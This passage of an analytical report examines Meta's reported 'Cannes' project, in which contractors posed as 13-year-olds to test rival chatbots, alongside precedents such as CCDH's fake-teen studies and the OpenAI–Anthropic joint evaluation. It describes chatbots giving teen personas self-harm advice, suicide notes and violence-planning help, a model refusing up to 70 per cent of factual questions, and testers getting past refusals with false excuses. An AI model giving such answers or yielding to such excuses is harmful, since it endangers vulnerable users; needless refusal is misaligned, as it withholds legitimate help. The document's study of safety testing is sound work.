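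Meta's failure to warn the makers is ambiguous evidence of its purpose. Secrecy before a test has a technical justification, because a maker who knew about it could adjust the product in advance. That justification no longer applies once the round ends. If the August replies included dangerous advice to a supposed 13-year-old, Meta kept quiet about it while real teenagers went on using the service. That would be a serious criticism, but it would be compatible with a safety purpose limited to Meta's own products. In its public defence, Meta describes how companies "refine and improve their systems" but does not claim that Cannes was meant to protect other companies' users.

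Publication would have been fairly strong evidence against a purely competitive motive, since information that everyone has gives nobody much of an advantage, although a company could still publish selectively to embarrass a rival. Keeping results private is much weaker evidence for such a motive. Meta also kept its June 2025 red-team figures private, and that is no reason to doubt that those tests were about safety. NAAIMES warns that a system trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than it would on unfamiliar questions, which is a good reason to withhold the prompts but not the scores.

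Evidence of who had access to the data would come closest to showing how Meta used it. According to the encyclopaedia entry, the current philosophy in competitive intelligence is to deliver findings to people at all levels of the organisation. A safety project has more reason to confine disturbing material to the people who need it. Meta's account would be more credible if only safety and compliance staff had opened the spreadsheets, and less credible if the strategy department had them. A record of who opened the files would be stronger evidence than formal limits on access. Even then, the people who build Meta AI might need to see rivals' replies for good safety reasons.

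Meta could resolve most of the four unknowns by releasing the project's instructions, its scoring guide and a list of the systems it tested. The missing information does not in itself mean that Meta failed on any of the four points.

### Can both descriptions be true?

Meta could have wanted both safety and a competitive advantage from the beginning, or started with one aim and picked up the other later. The Next Web concludes that the two readings cannot both be true, but that holds only for their strongest forms, in which safety was either Meta's only aim or merely a pretence. A sincere safety project can also provide cover for something else, so proof that Meta's safety staff meant what they said would not fully answer the critics.

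Much of the disagreement comes from treating purpose, method and use as one question. Purpose is why Meta commissioned the testing, method is how the contractors carried it out, and use is what Meta did with the replies. A safety team might commission tests in good faith, contractors might run them under false identities, and a product manager might later use the results to plan a feature. A strategist might also order a completely open comparison for competitive reasons, and its main effect might be better answers for suicidal teenagers.

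Evidence about one of these therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another. The false birth dates concern Meta's method. They may be objectionable, but New Mexico's investigators and Common Sense Media also opened accounts for invented children, and neither was selling a chatbot. Meta's assurance that it does not train on competitor benchmarking covers only one use of the results. Ticong distinguishes training from studying the replies to compare safety behaviour, shape internal rules or check compliance, and the assurance doesn't rule out any of those.

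How a company uses the results can also change long after the testing ends. A spreadsheet that a safety team ordered for good reasons may stay on the company's servers, where a strategist could open it a year later.

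## Is secretly testing rivals with fake teen accounts standard practice?

Meta's public defence of Cannes depends on the claim that testing and benchmarking chatbot responses is "industry-standard practice". But its contractors also posed as minors, hid the tests from the companies concerned and sent tens of thousands of prompts, and a company could do any one of these things without the others. Meta also did not say whether "standard" meant that many companies do something or that the industry has agreed it is acceptable.

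### Comparing chatbots with their rivals

AI companies compare their products with their rivals'. In 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors working on Bard, Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini, had compared its answers with ChatGPT's. According to The Next Web, the contractors then rewrote Bard's answers to match or beat ChatGPT's. This is an awkward precedent for Meta because Google's contractors were using a rival's answers to improve their own product, and some critics suspect Meta of doing roughly the same with Cannes.

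Google later compared Gemini with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. TechCrunch obtained internal documents about the work in December 2024. Contractors had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, on criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness, according to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*. Claude's answers tended to be more cautious about safety, so Google also learned something about a competitor's guardrails from a general comparison of quality.

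Google DeepMind spokesperson Shira McNamara said that comparing models' outputs was standard industry practice and denied that Google had used Claude to train Gemini. iPhone in Canada's *Google Leverages Anthropic’s Claude to Enhance Gemini AI Performance* (2024) reports that Google did not confirm whether it had Anthropic's permission. Google was both a rival of Anthropic and an investor in it.

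OpenAI's tests of Claude covered subjects closer to those of Cannes. WIRED reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through developer access and systematically compared it with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, who told WIRED it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety".

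After journalists learned of their tests, Google, OpenAI and Meta all gave much the same defence, that such testing is normal, which a company in that position has an obvious reason to say. Anthropic's view is better evidence because Anthropic was the one complaining. Even as it cut off OpenAI's access over an alleged breach of contract, it said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations" and described this as standard practice. Meta is right at least that companies test each other's chatbots, including on very unpleasant subjects.

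But the reports on Google and OpenAI do not describe anyone pretending to be a child. Techzine reported that Google's contractors judged answers inside Google's own comparison platform. OpenAI used developer access, which Anthropic could trace and withdraw. The Cannes contractors used throwaway email addresses and invented names, so their prompts would have looked like messages from unrelated teenagers. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had no obvious way to connect the accounts with Meta, so they could not easily object.

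### Testing with the other company's consent

OpenAI and Anthropic also tried a more open approach, testing each other's models and publishing the results on 27 August 2025, the month the 45,000-prompt round of Cannes ended. Each company used its own internal safety evaluations, and both relaxed some safeguards that sat outside the models and would have interfered with the tests, as OpenAI (2025) explained in its half of the results.

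OpenAI tested two versions of Claude and compared them with four of its own models. It looked at whether the models followed their developers' instructions over a user's, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed (roughly, pursued a hidden aim). Claude did well at following developers' instructions but was worse than two of OpenAI's models at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. In the tests for made-up facts, it refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore criticized a competitor's product in public with that competitor's cooperation.

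Anthropic's tests found several areas where OpenAI's models needed improvement, including their willingness to cooperate with people trying to misuse them. OpenAI said these findings broadly matched its own research priorities. It had already released a newer model, GPT-5, when the results came out, but it still learned what Anthropic had found. By contrast, the companies that Meta tested learned nothing from Cannes until WIRED reported on it.

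OpenAI also acknowledged limits on what the comparison could prove. Human testers had developed some of the hostile conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular models. OpenAI then replayed the same messages to other models, which could do well because their weaknesses lay elsewhere. The same problem could affect Cannes. If Covalen's workers developed prompts by finding ways around Meta AI's guardrails, the results would tend to make the other chatbots look safer than Meta's. Prompts developed against ChatGPT could instead make Meta AI look safer than ChatGPT.

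Meta could fairly object that this kind of evaluation would not have shown what a 13-year-old sees. OpenAI tested Claude through a programming interface with some safeguards relaxed, whereas Meta would have needed to test the consumer product with its safeguards on. But a company could run that test with its rival's consent. Google, for example, could agree to let Meta test Gemini at some point over the next three months without knowing which accounts Meta would use.

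Although AI companies routinely compared products, the joint evaluation suggests that by August 2025 they had not agreed on how to test the safety of each other's. OpenAI called the evaluation "first-of-its-kind", and Anthropic hoped it would help to "establish production-ready best practices", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Two leading companies would hardly have needed to establish best practices if the industry already had them.

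OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated despite their commercial rivalry. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month. The tests may have been over by then, but the two companies still published the results.

### Adults posing as teenagers

Watchdogs commonly pose as teenagers to test chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, did so for *Fake Friend*, its August 2025 study of ChatGPT. Its researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed and suicidal, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and recorded conversations of up to two hours.

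When ChatGPT refused, the researchers tried simple excuses, such as that the request was for a friend or a presentation. They also accepted some of the chatbot's offers to continue. Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT had given Bridget advice on self-harm and Brad a personal plan for getting drunk. After 72 minutes, it had written suicide notes for Bridget. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour before giving detailed plans for it, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

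CCDH then sent each of the 60 prompts through OpenAI's programming interface 20 times. Its researchers read all 1,200 replies and marked 638 (53 per cent) as harmful, meaning they could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The 53 per cent figure is a share of 1,200 replies from a separate automated test that did not use the fake teenagers' accounts, although Education Week (2025) connects those replies with the teenagers' conversations. It therefore measures how the model answered these prompts, not how ChatGPT treated users who had registered as 13. CCDH's summary is also slightly imprecise, because it refers to harmful responses to 53 per cent of prompts. The model gave at least one harmful reply to 36 of the 60 prompts, or 60 per cent.

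In the recorded conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts produced harmful replies, compared with 36 in the automated test. CCDH suspected that hidden instructions in the consumer version made ChatGPT more compliant. The researchers' persistence may also explain some of the difference, because they could push back when ChatGPT refused and the automated test could not. Either way, the difference supports Meta's choice to test the consumer products.

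CCDH worked with CNN on a second study, on violence, published on 11 March 2026. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The accounts gave locations in the United States and Ireland, and the tests produced more than 700 replies, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. The ten included Meta AI and all three chatbots that Meta was secretly testing.

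Eight of the ten helped the supposed attackers in more than half of their replies. Perplexity did so every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If the replies were spread evenly, each chatbot gave about 70, so only about two replies separated Perplexity from Meta AI. That difference is too small to show which was worse, but both did badly on these prompts.

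Many of the chatbots mixed references to crisis support with specific details that would help someone carry out an attack, according to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026). A scoring guide that credited every mention of a helpline would have passed some dangerous answers. This is one reason the missing scoring guide for Cannes matters.

CCDH and CNN's study was similar to the comparison that Meta says it was making, though on a different subject. It tested Meta AI and its competitors on the same scenarios while Cannes was running. Meta responded that it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had no such chance to fix any failures that the Cannes contractors found.

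Common Sense Media and New Mexico's investigators had also posed as teenagers to investigate Meta, so the method is fairly standard among people who investigate technology companies. No other AI company is publicly known to have used it on a rival.

### What was unusual about Cannes

The table compares Cannes with the best-documented precedents. "None known" means that none appear in the coverage, which does not prove there were none.

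| Test | Tester sells a rival chatbot | Fake minors | Reported size | Tester published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Claude | Yes | None known | Not reported | None known |
| OpenAI on Claude, internal | Yes | None known | Not reported | None known |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, joint | Yes | None known | Six models in OpenAI's half | Yes |
| CCDH on ChatGPT | No | Yes | 1,200 automated replies and three sets of conversations | Yes |
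| CCDH and CNN on ten chatbots | No | Yes | More than 700 replies | Yes |
| Cannes | Yes | Yes | More than 45,000 prompts in one round | No |

Every part of Cannes except perhaps its size has a precedent, but none of the other tests combined them. In Cannes, a company that sells a chatbot had its contractors pose as children to question competitors' chatbots, and kept the answers to itself.

Other chatbot tests have been run in secret, as Cannes was. Google and OpenAI don't appear to have announced their internal comparisons, and a watchdog that told ChatGPT's makers which accounts were fake would spoil its own test. But a watchdog discloses its methods when it publishes. OpenAI could read CCDH's 60 prompts, try them and dispute the labels. It might argue, for example, that a question about whether skin-picking delays healing is reasonable and that a good answer would do no harm. Nobody outside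 Meta and Covalen can check the Cannes results in this way.

Publication also helps offset the watchdogs' own bias. CCDH is independent of the chatbot companies, but it campaigns for regulation and invites readers of its report to donate, so it has an interest in alarming results. Readers can allow for that because they know who ran the tests and how. With Cannes, they would have to allow for Meta's interest in its competitors' failures without seeing the method or the scores.

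The size of Cannes is harder to judge. One round had more than 37 times as many prompts as CCDH's automated test. A sample of 1,200 independent replies gives a failure rate to within about three percentage points, though CCDH's margin is wider because it repeated 60 prompts instead of writing 1,200. With 15,000 independent replies, each chatbot's share if the Cannes round was split evenly, the margin would be less than one point, which is more precision than anyone needs to find that a guardrail fails half the time.

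A large sample is more useful if the tester wants to compare subgroups. If Meta wanted separate failure rates for five subjects in three languages, 15,000 prompts would give it 15 groups of 1,000, each with a margin of error of about three points. An engineer could then tell whether a chatbot handled questions about eating disorders worse in French than in English. A product strategist might also want 45,000 examples of how competitors talk to teenagers. The scale of Cannes is unusual, but it is consistent with either safety research or competitive intelligence.

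Large numbers of fake conversations can also affect the companies being tested. CCDH turned off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models, so that its invented crises and ChatGPT's harmful replies would not become training material. Nobody has reported whether the Cannes contractors took this simple precaution. If they didn't, thousands of messages from imaginary children in distress could have entered the training data of Meta's rivals. The messages might also have distorted a company's estimates of how many young users needed help.

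### Rumman Chowdhury's objection

Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, reviewed some of the Cannes prompts for WIRED. She said that a large project running for months through "dummy accounts masquerading as children" was "outside what is usually described as 'industry standard' evaluation". According to The Next Web, she also criticized the project for occupying a "governance gray zone" in which companies can use safety as "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

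The known precedents support Chowdhury on the norms. She objected to the use of fake children, not to comparison itself, so examples like Google's tests of Claude, which didn't involve fake children, don't refute her. But companies have good reason to hide tests like these. Cannes ran for at least eight months before the public heard of it, and other companies may have similar projects. If they do, Meta could be right that the practice is common. Chowdhury could still be right that the industry doesn't describe it as standard, since a practice that every company hides is hardly an agreed norm.

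Chowdhury's point about cover is harder to assess. It is convincing as a warning about what companies could get away with. The industry has no agreed rules for testing a competitor's safety, so a company can call almost any study of a competitor's chatbot a safety evaluation, and outsiders have little to check the label against. But an accusation against Meta needs evidence of how the company used the results, which the documents do not provide. Chowdhury would have learned a good deal about the method from the material she saw, but probably little about what Meta's managers did with the replies.

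"Anticompetitive" is also a stronger word than "competitive". A carmaker that buys a rival's car and takes it apart is competing, and so is a chatbot company that studies another's refusals. Whether Meta harmed competition is partly a matter for antitrust law. Meta could have used safety as an excuse to seek an advantage over its rivals without harming competition.

Meta has not answered Chowdhury in detail, but it could make a reasonable case for the tests. Someone has to find out how chatbots treat a 13-year-old who is thinking about suicide, and using adults with invented accounts avoids the indefensible alternative of testing on a real child. Secrecy helps because a company that knew about the tests might tighten its guardrails until they were over. The benefits could be large, as Ticong suggests, since Meta's AI tools are built into platforms where many teenagers spend their time.

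The argument about sparing children is a good defence of fake accounts. It would justify their use by Meta's contractors as well as by CCDH's researchers, although it doesn't address the distress that some contractors felt. The argument about warning is weaker, because it justifies secrecy only while each test is running. A restaurant doesn't know which day the health inspector will come, but it knows that inspections happen and gets the report afterwards, whereas OpenAI, Google and Character.AI got no report.

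Unlike a health inspector, Meta competes with the businesses it tested. It could have paid an independent group to run the tests with Meta's prompts and report the same failure rates to its engineers. Meta might reply that its staff needed to read the actual answers to improve Meta AI, and that outside studies were too small to provide enough of them. That is plausible, but the arrangement's usefulness to Meta doesn't make it standard practice.

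### Meta's complaint about the Journal's tests

Meta criticised this kind of testing when journalists did it to its own chatbots. In April 2025, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors, Meta dismissed the scenario as "so manufactured" that it was "hypothetical". By August at the latest, contractors working for Meta were writing or sending messages from fictional children to rival chatbots.

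Meta could try to reconcile the two positions by saying that it objected only to the impression that the Journal's conversations were typical, and never doubted that hostile tests are useful to engineers. That is a reasonable position, since hostile tests don't measure typical use. But Meta would then have to accept the same limit on Cannes, whose results could not show that a rival's chatbot was more dangerous than Meta AI in everyday use.

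But Meta also called such use "hypothetical", which suggests that teenagers don't really steer chatbots towards sex, not just that they rarely do. If Meta believed that, it is hard to see why it would pay people to send its rivals' chatbots prompts about sex and romance in the voices of teenagers. Meta also restricted sexual role-play on minors' accounts after the Journal's tests, which suggests that it took the results more seriously than its statement implied.

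The Journal's case for its method was, if anything, stronger than Meta's. Its reporters did not compete with Meta, asked it for comment and published their findings, which led Meta to change its product. Meta now says that testing whether chatbots are safe and age-appropriate is responsible. If so, its complaint about the Journal's use of invented teenagers was at best badly overstated.

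## Did the testing break the rivals' terms or the law?

Cannes very probably broke the rivals' terms of service, the contracts that users accept when they open an account. It is much less likely to have broken the law. None of the three companies is known to have sued Meta or Covalen, so no court has ruled on either question.

### The companies' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force from 1 January 2026, require accurate registration details and forbid users to bypass safety mitigations or use a chatbot's output to develop competing models. Covalen's Dublin staff probably accepted the separate version for people who live in the European Economic Area, which includes Ireland. That version also bans bypassing safeguards and building competing models,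 according to quotations published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

Both documents took effect after the August 2025 round, the only one whose size is known. OpenAI's changelog shows that its January 2025 usage policies applied then. Older OpenAI wording, copied on the website of another company, WiredWhite, bars users from circumventing safeguards "unless supported by OpenAI" or done for research that meets certain conditions. It is unclear whether this wording was still in force in August 2025. If it was, Meta has a somewhat better argument for the August round than for the later testing, though it would still have to show that Cannes met the conditions.

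Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024, well before the first known round of testing. It bars users from bypassing safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". Google says it may make exceptions on scientific or educational grounds, among others, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

Google's general terms of service are stricter. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy* quotes a ban on "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" outside Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. Adversarial prompting means writing prompts meant to make a system fail, which is a fair description of Cannes. But Google last updated the quoted version on 5 May 2026, two weeks after the last known date of the testing. Google may well have had the same clause earlier, but this record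 doesn't prove it.

Character.AI prohibits misrepresenting personas and evading technical measures, according to Ticong. Its terms also tell people under 13, or under 16 in the European Economic Area and the UK, not to sign up, according to Terms.Law (2026), an automated review of the contract. The review dates the current terms to 27 August 2025, so most of the August round probably took place under an earlier version.

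| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Banned if "unsolicited" | Adversarial prompting banned outside Google's programmes | No clause known |
| Evading safeguards | Banned | Banned | Evading technical measures banned |
| False identity | Registration details must be accurate | Fake accounts banned | Misrepresented personas banned |
| Competing models | Using output to develop them banned | Using output to develop any machine learning model banned | No clause known |
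| Exceptions | Testing that OpenAI has asked for | At Google's discretion | None known |

### Which rules did the contractors break?

The false birth dates are the clearest breach. OpenAI requires accurate registration details, and an invented name and age are not accurate, whatever the reason for them. Google's ban on fake accounts and Character.AI's ban on misrepresented personas seem to cover them too. Another Google clause, also quoted by ConductAtlas, covers people who misrepresent who they are "in order to violate these terms", so it applies only if the testers meant to break some other rule. Ticong also mentions Google's restrictions on misleading activity, but these fit poorly because the relevant line is about impersonating an individual, living or dead, and the Cannes children were fictional.

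OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, and it had not asked Meta for any. Meta's whole public defence is that Cannes was safety testing, which strengthens the case that the testing after 29 October 2025 broke the ban. The ban might not apply if Cannes was market research.

It is harder to say whether the contractors circumvented safeguards. A tester who asks ChatGPT where to buy pills and accepts a refusal has only tested the guardrail, but one who answers the refusal with a false excuse, as the CCDH researchers did in their study of ChatGPT, has come much closer to circumventing it. Without the full conversations, nobody can tell how far the Cannes workers went to get past refusals.

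Whether Meta broke the clauses on competing models depends on what it did with the replies. Meta denies training on them, but OpenAI's terms used the word "develop", which could cover more than training. For example, Meta might have broken the clause if a team used ChatGPT's answers to write rules for Meta AI.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, now explicitly forbid using its output to prepare training data, score answers or select examples for a rival model. The ban also applies to anyone who does this "through someone acting on your behalf", which would include an outsourcing firm such as Covalen. These rules came too late to apply to Cannes. They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within those limits, so a competitor may compare ChatGPT's coding with its own chatbot's. But they keep the ban on unsolicited safety testing, which apparently covers comparing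 the two chatbots' answers about suicide.

Some of OpenAI's other terms are less relevant. One prohibits extracting output automatically, but the contractors copied replies by hand. Another bans sharing account credentials, but there is no evidence that the contractors did so.

### What the companies replied

Character.AI objected most firmly. A spokesperson said the testing broke the company's terms of service, according to The Next Web, and called it a violation of "the characters and worlds our community has created". The company also said it had not authorised the testing, 爱范儿 reported.

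OpenAI said it was looking into the issue and declined to comment further. It does not appear to have announced a result in the five months since.

Google said it had not approved the tests and did not know their purpose. It also said it could not tell from the available information whether they broke its terms, according to The Decoder. This seems to conflict with The Next Web's statement that all three companies bar this kind of testing.

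The two reports are compatible, because The Next Web was describing Google's rules and Google was commenting on particular tests it had not seen. To apply the rules, Google would need at least some of the prompts or account names, and it would have to decide whether an exception was justified. Google may also have had reason to be cautious, because its own contractors had compared Gemini with Claude and a strict public position on testing rivals could have been embarrassing.

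Still, The Next Web's summary oversimplifies. The only Character.AI rules it cites ban harmful, exploitative and illegal content, not testing. OpenAI is the only one of the three known to explicitly prohibit safety testing.

### Could the companies sue for breach of contract?

California law governs OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe. Under that law, a claimant suing for breach of contract generally has to prove that the contract was valid, that it met its own obligations, that the defendant broke the contract and that the breach caused it harm. The breach would probably be the easiest of these to prove.

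OpenAI would first have to show who was bound by the contract. The people who clicked "accept" were contract workers in Dublin. OpenAI's terms let someone open an account for an organisation if they have the authority to accept the terms on its behalf. OpenAI could argue that the workers were acting for Covalen, and Covalen for Meta. It could also bring a separate claim that Meta induced others to break their contracts. OpenAI could in theory sue the workers, but that would be cruel and would recover very little.

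Harm would be harder to prove. If the August round was split evenly, each company answered about 15,000 prompts. At an assumed one cent per reply, the computing cost each company about $150. The companies might also claim the cost of investigating or of removing false conversations from their records. They could potentially claim far more for the competitive value of the replies, but they would need evidence of what Meta did with them.

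OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes but let either side ask a court for an order to stop unauthorised use. Such an order would have limited value if Cannes has already ended. The usual penalty for breaking terms of service is losing the account, which has little effect on a tester who has a spreadsheet of spare accounts.

Character.AI has less time to sue than the others. Its terms bar any claim filed more than a year after it arose, according to Terms.Law. For a breach in August 2025, the deadline was August 2026, two months after WIRED revealed the project. The terms make an exception for the European Economic Area, which might cover accounts opened in Dublin. Courts also sometimes start the period later when the injured party could not have known about the breach.

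Character.AI has also gone bankrupt. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general have asked a court to block the sale of users' chat histories, including those from 2.1 million minors' accounts. Bankruptcy would not erase a claim against Meta. In the United States, a bankrupt company's legal claims normally pass to its estate, which can pursue or sell them to repay creditors, and the law can extend a deadline for suing that had not passed when the company filed for bankruptcy. But creditors would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit over such small provable losses.

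The sale could also be connected to Cannes. Unless someone has deleted the dummy accounts, some of the records on offer that appear to come from distressed children may come from adult employees of Covalen.

### Was it unauthorised access?

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose.

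One of Meta's own lawsuits helps its case here. Meta, then called Facebook, sued Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' data from several social networks. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms of use was not enough by itself to violate the anti-hacking law. The court found that Power did violate the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it.

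On that reasoning, Cannes was probably not hacking. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI offered accounts to the public, and they could not tell Meta to stop because they didn't know about the project. The false ages don't change this much, since a user who registers as a teenager normally gets less access than one who registers as an adult. That would change if contractors kept opening accounts after a company had banned them, or got around an age check to reach a closed service. Nobody has reported what the contractors did when Character.AI closed its open-ended chat to under-18s.

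A company suing under the act would usually also have to show at least $5,000 in losses. The computing costs would be far below that, though the cost of investigating might count toward the total.

Irish law could also apply, because the contractors worked in Dublin. Its main hacking offence involves accessing an information system by infringing a security measure, without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. It is doubtful that entering a false date of birth on a sign-up form meets that definition.

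### Trade secrets and "improper means"

One contractor worried that Cannes amounted to taking data from rivals. That would violate American trade-secret law only if the data was secret, had economic value because it was secret, and its owner had taken reasonable steps to protect it. Whoever acquired the data must also have used "improper means" or known that someone else had.

Federal trade secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring information, and the contractors misrepresented who they were. But the information must also be secret, and an individual ChatGPT reply is not, because anyone with an account could ask the same question and get a similar reply. OpenAI's terms also assign its rights in the output to the user, which makes it difficult to describe copying that output into a spreadsheet as theft.

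OpenAI might make the more ambitious claim that Meta could learn its confidential safety rules from thousands of replies together, for example by finding the point at which a chatbot starts refusing. Meta would answer that working out how a product behaves by using it is reverse engineering, which federal law does not count as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets similarly treats observing, studying or testing a publicly available product as lawful. OpenAI's contract bans reverse engineering, but breaking that ban would not make a chatbot's public behaviour secret.

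The claim would be stronger if contractors had tricked a chatbot into revealing its maker's hidden instructions, but they didn't ask for these in any of the prompts described in the coverage.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is even less likely to apply to the testing itself, despite Chowdhury's warning that safety could be a cover for "anticompetitive practices". The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and bars a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than offering a better product.

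Meta's agreement with Covalen was an order for testing, not a deal to limit competition. Meta's competitors agreed to nothing, because they didn't know about the testing. If Meta and Google had secretly exchanged plans for prices or new products, regulators would have had good reason to investigate, since sharing such information can help rivals avoid competing. But studying a competitor's product without its help usually strengthens competition.

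The testing alone also doesn't look like exclusion, because asking Gemini questions doesn't prevent Google from selling it. Meta would have to do something more with the results, such as use them to block a rival's access to customers. A monopoly claim would also require proof that Meta has power in a particular market.

Antitrust law may have given Meta a small incentive to test in secret, because open testing requires competitors to talk to each other, which tends to make lawyers nervous. But OpenAI and Anthropic did test openly in their joint evaluation.

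### Sexual prompts in a child's voice

Of the legal risks, the contractors most feared creating or preserving child sexual abuse material. According to The Next Web, the two online speech lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the prompts neither solicited such material nor amounted to illegal obscenity.

This is reassuring, though they saw only examples. If prompts about sex or romance were as common in the August round as in the spreadsheet WIRED reviewed, the round contained about 2,900 of them. A lawful prompt can also produce an unlawful reply, and the contractors could not know what a chatbot would write.

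American federal law also treats images and text differently. The law on child sexual abuse material mainly covers images and video, while written descriptions generally fall under obscenity law, which is harder to violate. None of the Cannes images described in the coverage was sexual, so most of the risk came from text, at least under American law. The workers were in Ireland, and none of the coverage includes an Irish lawyer's view of the spreadsheets.

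A prompt can be legal and still break a company's rules. OpenAI's 2025 policies ban "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", with no stated exception for adults testing a safeguard. OpenAI also monitors its services for attempts to sexualise children and reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. There is no evidence that Cannes triggered such a report, but if it did, people who work to find abused children may have spent time on a fictional case.

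Meta could have reduced the workers' risk by agreeing with the other companies in advance on how to handle such replies. It could also have given contractors written legal advice and a way to stop a conversation and report it. Meta may have given them this advice, but the workers who spoke to WIRED evidently did not feel protected.

### The case for a safe harbour

Not every breach of these terms is misconduct. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing was already in force when CCDH and CNN ran their tests on violence in November and December 2025. Read literally, the ban covered that study as well as Cannes, but few people outside the AI companies would say that knowing the results left the public worse off.

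Terms like these can deter useful research even if companies never enforce them. A university scientist who relies on ChatGPT for other work may not want to risk a ban, and a small charity may not be able to afford a lawyer. Uncertainty about what the terms prohibit makes this worse. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of AI companies' contracts, found that the terms changed over time and varied widely in how specifically they restricted use. It also describes a wider trend of online platforms reducing, charging for or removing researchers' access to data.

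Google said it added exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses that might otherwise break its rules. These help researchers only a little, because Google decides what qualifies and a researcher who guesses wrong could lose an account.

Some AI researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Software companies already publish similar policies for security flaws, which tell outside hackers what they may try and how to report what they find. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists one that defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities. The proposal would extend similar protection to people who test for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, such as a chatbot giving a suicidal teenager advice on methods.

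AI companies may reasonably worry that predators would abuse a safe harbour by calling themselves researchers. From a single conversation, OpenAI can't easily distinguish a researcher posing as a child from a predator looking for sexual content about children. A safe harbour would therefore need a way to identify testers. For example, they could register their accounts with a neutral body, which would confirm that they were testers if the company flagged them. The company wouldn't know about the test in advance, so it couldn't prepare for it.

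### Should a safe harbour protect competitors?

The simplest rule would exclude any company that sells a rival chatbot. Competitors have an obvious reason to abuse the protection, and they can usually afford lawyers. The rule would keep Meta from citing child safety to get free access to its rivals' products.

But a chatbot's dangerous answer is just as dangerous when a competitor finds it. AI companies also employ many of the people best at this kind of testing, and they can pay for far more of it than a charity. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of each other were useful partly because both companies knew where to look.

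It would be better to let competitors test chatbots under stricter conditions than academics. They could register the test beforehand, keep the replies away from people who build or market products, and report serious failures within days. They would also publish their methods and results, as CCDH did. These conditions would remove most of the benefit for a rival seeking a private advantage, while barely hindering one that wanted only to make chatbots safer.

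No such scheme existed, and Cannes would not have qualified for one, because Meta told the makers nothing and published nothing. Meta could have asked each company for permission, but a refusal would have left it with no permitted way to find out how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old. The lack of a permitted alternative is the best excuse for breaking the terms, though it would be much more persuasive if Meta had reported its findings after the August round.

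### What a breach would show about Meta's purpose

Most of the likely breaches reveal little about why Meta ordered the tests. Testers would have needed accounts with false birth dates and wanted to keep OpenAI from noticing whether the purpose was safety research or competitive intelligence. A finding that Cannes was "unsolicited safety testing" would confirm that it broke the rule, but would also support Meta's account of the project's purpose.

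Proof that Meta used the replies to develop a competing model would be much more damaging, because the clause concerns the use that critics suspect. Even such proof might show only what Meta decided to do after the contractors had finished.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could help settle why Meta ran the tests. The rival companies could demand Meta's instructions to Covalen and its internal messages about the results, which would be better evidence of purpose than anything in the terms of service. But they would have to think a lawsuit was worth the expense, and OpenAI and Google might then have to answer similar questions about how they test their own rivals' chatbots.

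## What could Meta do with the results?

The documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the replies that Cannes collected, so most claims about their use are inferences. The direct evidence is a phrase from Covalen and a denial from Meta that covers only training. Meta's published reports on its own models, which describe how it compares them with rivals, are more informative than either.

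### What Covalen's words could mean

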